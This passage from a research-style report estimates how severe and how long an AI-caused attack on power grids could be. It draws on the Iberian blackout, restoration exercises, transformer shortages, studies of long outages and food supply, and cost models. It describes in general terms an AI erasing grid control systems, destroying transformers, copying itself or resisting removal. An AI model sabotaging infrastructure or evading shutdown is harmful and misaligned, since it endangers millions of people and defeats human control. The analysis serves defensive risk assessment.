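The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, found that too little equipment in Spain was controlling voltage quickly enough before the blackout of 28 April 2025. Wind and solar plants did not adjust to changes in voltage, and some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Staff had to connect the shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 p.m. they had about 58% of the reactors' capacity in use and no time to connect the rest.

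Starting at 12:32:57, three groups of power plants disconnected within about 20 seconds, removing roughly 2,000 megawatts. Each loss pushed the voltage higher, which made more plants disconnect. The lines to France and Morocco disconnected at 12:33:21, and the grid collapsed completely three seconds later. Automatic systems had cut off some customers, but that defence works against falling frequency and cannot lower excessive voltage. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British energy research centre, rejects the popular explanation that Spain simply had too much renewable energy.

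The Spanish government's inquiry, published by La Moncloa, found no signs of a cyberattack in the records of control centres and power companies, though some companies' records were incomplete. The European panel also lacked data from Spain, so it could not find out why some generators had disconnected before the blackout, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. These gaps leave some details open, but the rise in voltage explains the collapse without a cyberattack.

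Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, ruled out cyberterrorism the day after the blackout, according to *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the country's emergency medical services. By then its engineers had nearly finished the restart. After a real attack, engineers would also have to either restore power before anyone knew whether the control computers were safe, or leave customers without it while investigators checked.

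### The restart, hour by hour

Spain planned to create several powered islands, some around hydroelectric stations and others around the connections to France and Morocco, and then join them. The times below come from ENTSO-E (2025) and La Moncloa.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | Power from France reaches northern Spain |
| 13:04 | Power from Morocco reaches southern Spain |
| 13:07 | The first Spanish customers get power back |
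| By 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric stations begin black starts |
| 14:46 | All Spanish nuclear plants have outside electricity for their own equipment |
| 15:14 | The first fuel-burning or nuclear station reconnects |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Two Portuguese stations complete black starts after earlier attempts failed |
| 17:49 to 19:53 | Engineers join the main Spanish islands |
| 18:36 | Spain begins sending power to Portugal |
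| 22:30 | About half of Spanish demand is back |
| 00:22 | Portugal's high-voltage grid is complete |
| 04:00 | Spain's high-voltage grid is complete |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand is back |

Published figures for the length of the blackout differ because they measure different things. Digital Substation gives 12 hours for Portugal and 16 for Spain, which matches how long it took to fully restore each country's high-voltage grid. Some homes got power back later, when their local networks were restored. Spain ended its state of emergency at 2:36 p.m. the next day, 26 hours after the collapse.

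The average customer was without power for less time, about ten hours. This estimate combines the other figures with reports that about a fifth of demand was back by 7:37 p.m. (Enlit) and 61% by midnight (Strategic Energy, 2025). The earlier formula, which assumed that power returns at a steady rate, gives a little over nine hours, so it works fairly well here.

If the roughly 55 million people affected went without power for an average of ten hours, the blackout came to about 23 million person-days, or 3% of GovAI's threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken an average of almost 13 days without power for the same number of people. Two countries lost their entire grid, but engineers could restart it so quickly that the blackout did not qualify as a catastrophe.

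The authorities reported eight deaths, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Konstantinoudis and Riou attribute half of them to carbon monoxide and fires from improvised sources of light, heat or power. They found little sign of excess deaths on the day of the outage. Most of the estimated excess in Spain came over the next two days, especially among women aged 85 and over. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage, Spain*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) estimated a similar excess of 147 deaths, but their interval includes zero.

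Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess of deaths in Portugal, but this is weak evidence that people were safer there than in Spain. About 1,000 people normally die in Portugal in three days, so a 2.4% rise, as estimated for Spain, would have meant about 24 extra deaths. The interval for Portugal runs from 65 fewer deaths than expected to 73 more, which is too wide to rule out a rise of that size. The weather was mild in both countries, which probably limited the deaths.

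### What slowed the restart, and what helped

La Moncloa's inquiry found that several power stations required to black start (start up without power from the grid) could not do so stably. They joined the grid only after power had reached them from elsewhere, which delayed the first stage of the restart.

Local networks caused a second delay. Several companies could not operate some of their substations remotely, even after power had returned to them, so they had to send crews. Control centres also had trouble communicating with the crews and, in at least one case, with each other. Restoring rural areas took more work because the same number of customers depended on more substations, spread further apart.

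Power from neighbouring countries made a large difference to how quickly service returned. French power reached Spain 11 minutes after the collapse, whereas Portugal's first successful black start took more than three and a half hours. If France had lost power too, Spain would have had to rely much more on its own black-start stations, some of which did not work properly.

Black-start stations have failed elsewhere too. When storms blacked out South Australia in September 2016, neither of the two stations contracted to restart the grid worked as planned. Power from the neighbouring state of Victoria helped engineers reconnect most customers by midnight. In March 2019, Venezuela had less outside help and a badly maintained grid. The grid collapsed again during the restart, and much of the country went without power for about a week.

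A very wide blackout would probably last for days even if the AI had damaged nothing. But if power returned steadily over one week, people would be without it for only three and a half days on average, so 200 million people would have to lose power to reach GovAI's threshold. To reach it while affecting fewer people, an AI would have to damage something that takes longer to repair.

### Opened switches, erased computers and destroyed transformers

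The length of an outage depends more on the kind of damage than on how sophisticated the attack was. The last column below uses the earlier formula and assumes the operator switches the AI off soon after the attack begins.

| Damage | Typical repair time | People who would have to lose power to reach GovAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Open switches | Hours to a few days | 1.4 billion, if repairs take one day |
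| Erased control computers | Days to weeks | 67 million, if repairs take three weeks |
| Destroyed large transformers | Months to years | 2 million, if repairs take two years |

The last row overstates the danger, because destroying a transformer seldom leaves its customers without power until a new one arrives. Grid companies can usually reroute power or ration it, as they have in Ukraine.

Repairing erased computers also takes longer than restoring the service they control. In 2015, Ukrainian crews restored power by hand within hours, but the power companies' control centres took months to recover fully. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers erased software in satellite modems, cutting off remote control of about 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe. The turbines kept generating power, but restoring the connections took weeks, and the satellite company Viasat shipped almost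 30,000 replacement modems.

A company with good backups can rebuild its computers quickly. After NotPetya, Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. It was also lucky, because the only surviving copy of an essential directory was on a computer in Ghana that a local power cut had taken offline before the malware could reach it. A utility that keeps an offline copy of its controllers' programs doesn't need such luck, but it must still check that the attacker did not alter the copy months earlier.

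In a 2007 test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a large diesel generator using only remote commands. But no publicly known cyberattack has destroyed a large transformer.

### Replacing large transformers

The largest transformers weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers usually build each one for a particular site. In mid-2025, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid. Demand from data centres and new power plants is one reason for the long waits, so the growth of AI makes this part of the grid harder to repair.

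Much of the wait for a replacement transformer is time spent in the factory's queue. In an emergency, governments could ask manufacturers to supply damaged substations first, and other utilities could give up transformers they had ordered. This would help most if the attacker had destroyed only a few. If hundreds of sites needed replacements, moving one order forward would delay another, and the speed of recovery would depend on how many transformers the factories could build.

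Some damage can be repaired. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California by shooting holes in their cooling systems. The owner needed 27 days to repair the substation but avoided a blackout by rerouting power.

American utilities share spare transformers through several programmes, including one the industry set up in 2006 to prepare for terrorist attacks and a company called Grid Assurance, which keeps equipment in secure warehouses for its subscribers. The utilities do not publish a full count of their spares, partly for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell how many losses the stock would cover. Even a full count would be an imperfect guide, because a spare with the wrong voltage or size may be useless at the damaged site.

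More flexible transformer designs could speed up restoration. In 2012, the US government and the electricity industry moved three specially designed transformers by road from St. Louis to Houston and had them running in less than a week. A compatible spare can therefore cut the wait for a replacement from years to days. But the crews had planned the move in advance, and the roads, fuel supplies and telephones were all working.

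### Exercises in restoring a damaged grid

The North American reliability organisation NERC holds GridEx, the continent's largest exercise in responding to attacks on the grid, every two years. In November 2023, more than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations practised for severe cyber and physical attacks, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. One recommendation was to find better ways to send critical data between control centres, according to the American Public Power Association.

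The latest GridEx exercise, in November 2025, involved more than 370 organisations, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) reports that the scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats. Afterwards, NERC recommended better communication between the people who run the grid and industry leaders, and closer work with military bases on their electricity needs, according to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*.

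Communication problems appeared in both exercises and in Spain, so this finding is probably sound. GridEx provides much less evidence on how long repairs would take, because participants do not black out a real grid or replace real transformers. Each organisation also adapts the scenario to its own system. Such an exercise can test whether a utility knows whom to ask for a spare transformer, but it can hardly show what happens when several regions need the same one.

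Grid operators also practise restarts on simulators. PJM (2026), which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., held a two-day drill in the spring. Participants praised the communication and the practice with alternative routes for sending power from black-start stations to other power stations. They also found minor problems with some restoration plans, and some simulators malfunctioned. Participants rated the drill 4.3 out of 5, which measures their satisfaction, not how fast they could restart the real grid.

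PJM's presentation also discusses a federal review of black-start stations that recommends improvements for extreme cold. Most of the black-start units in Texas failed in some way during the freeze of February 2021, when the grid came within minutes of a complete collapse. Cold could therefore make a blackout longer as well as deadlier.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military research agency, has tested the harder problem of restarting a grid while the attack continues. Its RADICS programme aimed to make it possible to restore power within a week of a cyberattack that had overwhelmed the utilities. In November 2018, DARPA brought engineers and security specialists to Plum Island, off Long Island, to restart a small but real grid in a scenario where the power had been off for a month.

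During the test, a team playing the attackers kept interfering with the restart and knocked out some sections the crews had already restored. The crews also could not assume that their control screens were accurate. DARPA's researchers gave them separate sensors to check the readings, tools to find the malicious software, and an emergency network that did not depend on the utilities' own computers. The test showed that a restart under attack is possible with this help, though much harder than an ordinary black start.

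But the island's grid was tiny, and some of the country's best specialists were there to help. DARPA did not test whether a few such teams could serve dozens of utilities in several regions at once. The continuing attack also makes the test more relevant to an AI that has copied itself or one whose operator refuses to switch it off.

### Defences that shorten an outage

If the equipment is intact, manual operation shortens an outage the most, because it works even when every control computer is unusable. The speed of restoration then depends on the number of trained people. Suppose a region has 1,000 substations that need a visit, and each crew can handle four a day. A hundred crews would finish in two and a half days, but 25 crews would need ten days.

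Separating the computers that control machinery from office networks and the internet shortens an outage, because an attacker can erase fewer controllers and there is less to rebuild. La Moncloa's inquiry found that some Spanish companies had not separated their networks well enough, although nobody had used this weakness to cause the blackout. Separation gives less protection against an AI that the utility itself has connected to the machinery.

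Communications that work without the public network save time at every stage of restoration, from finding the damage to telling crews which switch to close. ENTSO-E's final report makes recommendations on communication, black-start capability, testing and the reconnection of customers. Spain's market regulator, CNMC (2026), has also proposed improvements in other sectors the blackout affected.

Other services do not all return as soon as electricity does. After the American blackout of August 2003, people in Detroit had to boil their water for days because the system had lost pressure. In a 2018 study that Skinner describes, an American presidential advisory council warned that a hospital with power might still be unable to open without water and sewerage. The council also found that nobody understood well how long different services could manage without electricity. Estimates of repair time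 based only on the grid are therefore likely to be too low for hospitals and some other services.

Spare transformers would make little difference after an outage like the Iberian one, but they could shorten the worst cases by months or years. They are expensive and may sit unused for decades, so a utility has little commercial reason to buy enough of them for a national emergency. Manual control and tested black-start stations are better first investments because they help after storms and software faults as well as attacks.

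### American measures in 2026

On 26 August 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment in the high-voltage grid. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) invokes a law on emergency economic powers. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order 14421*, the order covers transformers, circuit breakers, control systems and protective devices, along with their software and remote access. It does not cover local distribution networks.

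The order bans an equipment purchase only if the Department of Energy decides that it involves a supplier linked to a listed country and poses an unacceptable risk, according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order Regarding Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026). The list begins with countries under certain American sanctions or arms embargoes, including China, and the department can add others. The department has until 24 December to publish detailed rules.

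The order could make a wide attack less likely if it removes a hidden weakness that many substations share, but it could also lengthen repairs. The United States imports most of its large transformers, mainly from countries that are not on the initial list, such as Mexico and South Korea. If the department restricts more suppliers before other factories can expand, utilities will wait longer for replacements and find it harder to build up spares.

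The department could also make utilities isolate, disconnect or replace equipment they already have, according to National Law Review's *President Trump Reissues First-Term Executive Order Targeting Foreign-Produced Bulk Power System Equipment*, though the department's legal power to order removal is uncertain. Isolating a suspicious remote connection causes little disruption if staff can still operate the equipment by hand. But disconnecting a transformer before its replacement arrives uses up spare capacity that the grid may need in an emergency.

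Planning for who would direct the recovery is less advanced. The US government grades cyber incidents from zero to five, where five means an imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the government or lives. CISA published a draft update of the national response plan in December 2024. The draft describes how agencies should coordinate but does not give instructions for restoring services.

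Andrew Faulhaber argues in CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* that CISA lacks clear authority to direct other agencies in a crisis. The group meant to coordinate them is informal, and an attack on several sectors could disrupt the communications it needs. Faulhaber proposes an operations centre where officials from CISA, the Department of Energy, the FBI, the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and state and local governments would work in the same room.

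The gap in authority is smaller for electricity than for other services. Since 2015, the energy secretary has been able to give utilities emergency orders once the president declares a grid security emergency. But the secretary can't use those orders to make a telephone company restore a control centre's lines first, or to decide which region's hospitals get scarce diesel. An operations centre could make such decisions faster if its staff know which substations, telephone exchanges and water works depend on one another.

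## Studies of outages lasting weeks or longer

No modern country has lost all its electricity for months, so the evidence on such an outage comes from models, official planning studies and past outages that are only partly comparable. The *Power Outage Incident Annex* (2025), from the American disaster agency FEMA, treats any power cut of more than 72 hours as long-term. Of the five past outages it describes, only Puerto Rico's after Hurricane Maria lasted for months, and it led to FEMA's longest airlift of food and water. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, utilities reconnected 99% of customers within two weeks. In all five cases, most of the country still had power and could send help.

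### A German study of two weeks without power

The most detailed official study, *What happens during a blackout* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2011), comes from the office that advises the German parliament on technology. It examines a power cut affecting several German states for at least two weeks, including how long each service could run on its batteries, generators and stocks. Part of the supporting work, described in EBP's *Consequences of a power outage on critical infrastructures*, covered an outage of about six weeks.

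| Time without power | What stops or runs out |
|---|---|
| Minutes | Electric trains, petrol pumps and home telephones; mobile networks overload |
| Hours | Most backup for water supply and sewage; batteries for the emergency services' radio |
| 1 day | Diesel on livestock farms; most doctors' surgeries and pharmacies close |
| 2 to 3 days | Backup power at most food warehouses and on federal government networks |
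| Several days | Food in shops; most bank branches that were still open; diesel in prisons |
| 1 week | Medical care, unless help arrives from outside |

Many of these limits depend on diesel, but Germany as a whole would not run short of it. The law requires large petroleum stocks, and tankers can fill up from above-ground tanks by gravity. Delivering the diesel would be harder, because traffic jams would block the roads and, without telephones, nobody would know which hospital would run out first. Larger tanks at each site would reduce the number of deliveries needed. Suppose 3,000 hospitals, water works and telephone exchanges each need diesel every day, and one tanker can visit ten of them a day. Supplying them all would take 300 tankers, but if each site could store three days' supply, 100 would be enough.

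Once the water pumps stop, homes on high ground get no water at all. Toilets stop flushing, and sewage thickens and blocks the pipes. The risk of fire also rises, because people cook and heat their homes with open flames and fire crews lose their water supply. Germany had 5,200 emergency wells, or about one for every 16,000 people.

Food warehouses hold large stocks, but most of the food is frozen or chilled. On farms that keep thousands of pigs or poultry, the animals may die within hours once the ventilation stops. The government could release its grain reserves and open large canteens. Petermann and colleagues still thought it very unlikely that enough food would reach everyone, partly because shops and warehouses could not exchange information about what they had or needed.

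Hospitals could run for some days on their own generators, so nursing homes and dialysis centres would send their patients there. Meanwhile, insulin, blood products and dialysis fluid would run low. Petermann and colleagues expected very large numbers of people to be dead or seriously ill by the end of the first week, but gave no figure.

They were less sure about public order. They expected some people to become aggressive and others to help their neighbours, and they called many common assumptions about panic and antisocial behaviour dubious. They also thought it would be "almost impossible to prevent a collapse of society as a whole".

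Later experience doesn't support that last judgement. Puerto Rican society did not collapse during its months without electricity, although roughly one resident in 1,100 died as a result of the hurricane and its aftermath. But the US mainland, which could send help, had about 100 people for every person on the island. If 100 million Americans lost power, as in GovAI's blackout, there would be only two or three unaffected Americans for each of them. The German study's figures are 15 years old, and it is probably more reliable about the order in which services fail than about how the crisis would end.

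### What governments plan for today

British planners assume a shorter outage. The Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)* describes a scenario in which all of Great Britain loses power in winter without warning. Engineers reconnect small pockets of customers within hours and a large share of demand within a few days, but full restoration takes up to a week. If power returned steadily over that week to about 67 million people, the outage would total roughly 235 million person-days, about a third of GovAI's threshold.

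The Cabinet Office adds that some critical services might take several months to restore, depending on the cause and the damage. It does not describe in detail how people would live in the meantime. Its separate scenario for a deliberate attack, *Cyber attack*, also ends in total failure of the grid, though the Cabinet Office notes that the comparable failures abroad had natural causes.

Officials think an outage could last longer than a week. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), planners use the worst plausible version of each risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. The 2026 register gives the loss of drinking water the highest impact rating, because new analysis found much greater effects on essential services than officials had expected. If hundreds of thousands of customers lost water or an outage lasted weeks or months, the authorities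 might consider moving people to places that still had water, which could work for one city but not for a whole country.

In an analysis of power cuts published in January 2025, Germany's government called the German grid one of the safest and most stable in the world, according to Euronews (2025). Such reliability suggests that blackouts will be rare, but it can also leave people unprepared. Petermann and colleagues found that the public tends to ignore the possibility of a blackout and quickly forgets the ones that occur.

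### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

People often repeat the claim that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year of losing the grid. The claim was originally about an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) from a nuclear weapon detonated high above the country, and the figure came from a novel.

At a House Armed Services Committee hearing on 10 July 2008, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described the plot of *One Second After*, a then-unpublished novel in which 90% of Americans are dead a year after an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) attack and only 25,000 people are alive in New York City. He asked William Graham, who chaired a commission that Congress had set up to study the EMP threat, whether this was realistic. "We think that is in the correct range," Graham replied, according to the transcript, *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (House Armed Services Committee, 2009).

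Graham then argued that nobody had seen a country of 300 million people lose its infrastructure, and that most Americans no longer provided their own food, as they had in an earlier era. He thought about 30 million people, or ten per cent of the population, could probably survive in a mainly rural economy. He did not cite any model of food stocks, disease, migration or aid in his answer.

History suggests that the land could feed more than the estimated 30 million people. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860 and 123 million in 1930, when only about one farm in ten had electricity. But farmers in 1930 had some 19 million horses and mules, as well as working railways and oil refineries. Modern farmers have few working animals and would lose much of their fuel, so the country might not be able to feed 123 million people. Neither figure shows how many people would die in the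 first year, which would depend on food stocks, imports and how quickly engineers restored some power.

The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes a less definite estimate from Lowell Wood, another member of the commission. Wood said that more than a year without power would kill tens of millions of people, "perhaps a great deal more". Tens of millions could mean anything from about 7% to 30% of the population at the time. Wood also said that most Americans would die, and compared what would be left with the country in the 1880s. The United States had 50 to 63 million people in that decade, about twice Graham's figure.

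The claim spread anyway. The Washington Examiner's *New worries about apocalyptic EMP attacks give congressional committee fresh life* suggests that it may be the commission's most lasting contribution, and notes that former CIA director James Woolsey and Peter Pry repeated it in a column about North Korea. When a critic, Gregory Kiley, called the figure bogus and said it came from the novel, Pry replied in the Washington Examiner's *EMP threat needs to be taken seriously* (2017) that it came from Graham's testimony. Both were partly right, since Graham endorsed the figure under questioning but Bartlett had taken it from the novel. Graham's endorsement is much weaker evidence for the figure than a calculation would be.

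The physical assumptions are also disputed. Graham told the committee that the 2003 blackout ended within two days because protective devices had prevented damage to the equipment, whereas a pulse would destroy many of those devices at once. In 2019, the Electric Power Research Institute, which American utilities fund, concluded from its own modelling that a single high-altitude explosion could black out a region but was unlikely to bring down the whole national grid or damage many large transformers. Members of the commission rejected this as too optimistic.

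This kind of damage would be harder for an AI to cause through computer networks than for someone to cause with a nuclear weapon. The weapon's pulse instantly reaches every exposed device within its range. An AI would have to find a route to each device, or a flaw that many of them share, and some protective devices have no connection it could use. Graham also named a widespread, well-coordinated cyberattack as a potentially catastrophic threat. But the 90% figure came from an answer about EMP, and it would apply to a cyberattack only if one left the whole country without power for about a year.

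### Growing food without industry

Researchers have studied the food supply in more detail. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated how harvests would change if the whole world lost its electrical grids and most of its industry. They list EMP attacks, solar storms, a pandemic so deadly that people stop going to work, and coordinated cyberattacks on many grids as possible causes. Several of them work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

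One study covered wheat, rice, corn and soybeans, which supply 57% of the calories in the human diet. It divided the world's farmland into small squares and fitted a statistical model of how yields vary with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, after allowing for climate and soil. It then used the model to predict yields without the industrial inputs. In the study's scenario, farmers ration the remaining stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticide in the first year, and yields fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks are gone, yields are 35% to 48% below normal.

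Crop losses would vary greatly by region. Parts of Europe, the Americas, India, China and Indonesia could lose up to 75% of their yields, while most African countries would lose much less because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs.

These estimates are probably too low in some respects. Moersdorf and colleagues lacked the data to include improved seed varieties, and they think this makes the losses look smaller. The model also compares farms that have tractors with farms that have long managed without them. A farmer in Kansas who suddenly lost a tractor would not have the oxen, tools or experience of a farmer who had always worked without one. The estimates also cover only the harvest per hectare, so they leave out the crops lost on land that nobody could plough.

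Even so, if yields fell by 48%, the amount people eat could fall by less. In 2013, Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated that people eat about 55% of the world's crop calories directly. Animals eat 36%, and biofuels and other industrial uses take the rest. If people ate the crops now fed to animals and stopped making biofuel, a 48% fall in yields would still leave nearly as many crop calories as people eat directly today. This comparison is rough and assumes that somebody can move the grain from the farms to the cities.

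In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) examined international trade in the same scenario. They used yields after stocks had run out and cut each country's exports in proportion to its harvest. In the model, most countries lost between a quarter and half of their food imports. This result is optimistic because ships, ports and payments keep working and governments do not ban exports to protect their own food supply. A country that lost 40% of its harvest might well stop exporting.

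Most of the proposed substitutes for industrial inputs are old. Farmers could replace some of the missing fertiliser with manure and by growing soybeans, which take nitrogen from the air. They could also return to draught animals and hand tools, though breeding enough animals would take years. ALLFED researchers have suggested running vehicles on gas made from wood, as many Europeans did during the Second World War, and using short-wave radio to tell people what to do. Other emergency foods they study, such as protein made from natural gas, are meant for disasters that block sunlight, and most of them need working factories.

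One researcher quoted in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* doubts that organic farming is the answer. The researcher argues that farmers respond to economic incentives, so it matters more that they can develop and profit from new methods suited to local conditions. This would be hard to arrange after a collapse, when payment systems might not work, so governments would have to encourage farmers to test such methods beforehand.

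The scenario requires every major grid to fail and stay down for more than a year, which is far more than any cyberattack has done. Even a severe solar storm might do less. The UK's National Audit Office says such a storm would likely cause localised power cuts in the country. The modelling therefore estimates how bad a global loss of industry would be, but it isn't evidence that an AI could cause one.

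### Could the damage be permanent?

Even the 90% claim does not imply extinction. 30 million Americans would survive, about the US population in 1860, a few decades before the country became the world's largest industrial economy. People elsewhere would also survive, many of them on farms that need little electricity.

Permanent collapse is harder to rule out than extinction, because people could survive without ever rebuilding an industrial society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) sets out what someone would have to show to establish such an outcome. The AI must have serious effects in the real world, these must spread widely, people must fail to stop them, the result must be a catastrophe for civilisation, and survival or recovery must then fail. Each step needs its own evidence, so proof that an AI could black out a continent would not prove the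 last step.

Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that widespread infrastructure failure would not by itself mean that the outcome is permanent. People live in many different places and conditions, and some could adapt. A society that has not recovered after ten years may still recover after fifty. Recovery also need not restore today's technology or institutions, as long as people keep the capacity for a viable future.

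Their argument is about what counts as proof, and they don't estimate any probabilities. It is a good reason not to infer that a disruption would be permanent because it is very large, but it does not show that permanent collapse is unlikely. Nobody can observe a permanent collapse before it happens, so governments have to decide on incomplete evidence how much to spend on preventing one.

Dense cities are the main reason for concern. Graham agreed at the 2008 hearing that the average city had about three days of food, and a city of ten million people cannot feed itself from parks and gardens. If its residents left on foot, they would soon exhaust the food and clean water in the surrounding countryside. A city could lose most of its people long before farmers had adapted. But the loss of many cities would be a catastrophe or a temporary collapse, and the collapse would be permanent only if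 something also stopped the survivors from rebuilding.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that different harms from AI could interact and do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. For example, false emergency messages could send people away from places that still had food. Bales claims only that a catastrophe from such interactions is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately sets aside ways AI might help people cope.

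Nuclear power stations need electricity to cool their fuel even after they shut down, and American plants typically keep about a week's diesel for their backup generators. If diesel deliveries failed for long enough, some plants could release radioactive material, which would force people to leave farmland they needed. This would make a regional disaster much worse, but large parts of the world have no nuclear plants nearby.

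Recovery is also harder when services have failed separately rather than in a cascade. If a blackout stops the water pumps, restoring power may restart them, but if an AI has also erased the water company's control programs, those must be repaired too, and there may be too few engineers for both jobs.

The strongest reason to expect recovery is that some region would probably keep its power. The world has many separate electrical grids, with different equipment, languages and owners. An AI that disabled one could not rely on the same method elsewhere, unless the grids shared a supplier or a flaw. One large industrial region that still had power could make transformers, fertiliser and fuel for others, though it might take years to supply a continent. Its government would have to be willing to help, which is less certain if the blackout was an act of war.

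People's willingness to cooperate is another reason for optimism, and four years of attacks on Ukraine's grid have provided better evidence of it than any model. Cooperation has limits, since neighbours can share a generator only while somebody has fuel for it. But it lets people ration food and repair equipment without fighting over every delivery, which gives engineers and farmers more time.

Societies have also rebuilt after enormous damage. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in a few years, yet most European states survived. With American help, West Germany and Japan passed their pre-war output within about ten years of their defeat in 1945. None of these cases involved the loss of industry everywhere, so none shows how quickly people could rebuild without outside supplies.

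A global collapse would also differ from earlier ones because people have already used much of the coal and oil that is easiest to reach. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks civilisation would probably recover even from a very deep collapse, but worries that a shortage of accessible coal could make a second industrial revolution harder. Survivors would have some advantages over people in 1800, including libraries, scrap metal, hydroelectric dams and the knowledge that modern technology is possible.

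Once a non-replicating AI's operator has switched it off, survivors can rebuild without new attacks from it. Hunger, disease or war could still delay recovery for decades, but survivors could start by repairing one dam or power station and expand from there.

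## Estimates of the cost and likelihood of a catastrophic attack

Researchers can estimate the cost of a very large blackout by comparing it with smaller past blackouts. The likelihood of an attack causing one is much harder to estimate, because nobody has attacked a grid on this scale and AI's abilities change within months. A scenario may be very unlikely even if its cost has been estimated in detail.

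### What a $100 billion blackout would involve

GovAI describes a $100 billion blackout in which about 100 million people lose power for roughly a week, which works out to about $143 per person per day.

This price seems reasonable given the cost of real blackouts. The August 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and is usually estimated to have cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. If the average person was without power for a day, that is roughly $140 to $350 per person-day in today's money. Spain's main employers' association estimated that the 2025 blackout cost the country €1.6 billion, which is about $100 per person-day. Both blackouts were short, so businesses could make up some of the lost work, which would be harder after a week-long blackout.

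The $100 billion covers only economic damage. If the blackout also killed about 7,000 people, valuing their lives as US regulators do would raise the total to about $170 billion.

GovAI calls a blackout of 700 million person-days four orders of magnitude (about 10,000 times) more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The 2015 attack in Ukraine caused about 56,000 customer-days of outage, which makes the ratio about 12,000 if each customer is counted as one person. But a customer is usually a whole household, so the actual ratio is about 5,000.

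An attack causing $10 billion in damage would be "qualitatively easier", according to GovAI. At the same cost per person-day, that would take 70 million person-days without power, such as 20 million people losing power for three and a half days. This is about three times the size of the Iberian blackout, which was an accident. The NotPetya cyberattack did about $10 billion in damage without causing a blackout, but no cyberattack has done $100 billion.

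### Why Lloyd's reached a higher total

The best-known earlier estimate comes from *Business Blackout*, a 2015 study by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge. In its fictional scenario, malware damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and 93 million people lose power. Half the area has electricity again within three days, but some places have none for two weeks, partly because power companies are reluctant to reconnect their other generators until they know what caused the damage.

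The study's three versions of the scenario differ mainly in how long repairs take. The person-days below are the 93 million people multiplied by the average number of days without power.

| Version | Average days without power | Person-days | Direct loss | Lost output over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 3.8 | 350 million | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| Middle | 8.1 | 750 million | $130 billion | $544 billion |
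| Extreme | 13.8 | 1.3 billion | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

The middle version is almost the same size as GovAI's blackout. Its direct loss, $173 per person-day in 2015 dollars or about $240 today, is also close to GovAI's $100 billion. Most of the apparent conflict between the $100 billion and $544 billion estimates therefore comes from what the larger total includes.

Lloyd's *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015) explains how the researchers estimated the direct loss. They estimated how much electricity customers would go without and multiplied it by the value of a kilowatt-hour to each industry. These values came from a survey of 267 business locations in Austria, which found that longer outages cost less per kilowatt-hour. The survey covered outages only up to 48 hours, so the researchers used the 48-hour value for the whole blackout. This would overstate the direct loss if the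 cost per kilowatt-hour kept falling after two days.

To estimate the lost output, the researchers assumed that exports from the affected region would stop and that consumption and labour productivity there would fall by half until power returned. They also assumed that confidence would fall by 5%, 10% or 20%, depending on the version. They put these assumptions into a model of the American economy and added up the shortfall from normal output over five years. In the model, the economy recovers before the end of the third year, but by then it has lost output worth about four times the direct cost.

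The weakest part of this estimate is the fall in confidence, because no blackout in a rich country has been large enough to test it. A British scenario from the same Cambridge centre, reported by Silicon UK, has nearly the same ratio of immediate to total cost, with £12 billion immediately and £49 billion over five years, but the shared source means this is not independent support. The direct loss is the better guide to the cost during a blackout, while the larger total is an informed guess about the aftermath.

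Very little of the cost comes from broken machinery. In the mildest version, insurers pay about $630 million for damaged generators, roughly 1% of the direct loss. They pay $21 billion in all, so businesses, households and governments bear most of the cost.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses a third method. It scales up the damage from past hurricanes to the whole United States to estimate the cost of a malfunctioning AI that blocks essential systems nationwide and resists removal. Hurricane Maria did about $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico, or 87% of the island's annual output. The same share of American output would be more than $25 trillion, but the same damage per person would total about $9 trillion. Both figures are probably much too high for an AI that only disabled services, because much of Maria's damage was to roads and buildings.

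### Can AI agents coordinate an attack on hundreds of targets?

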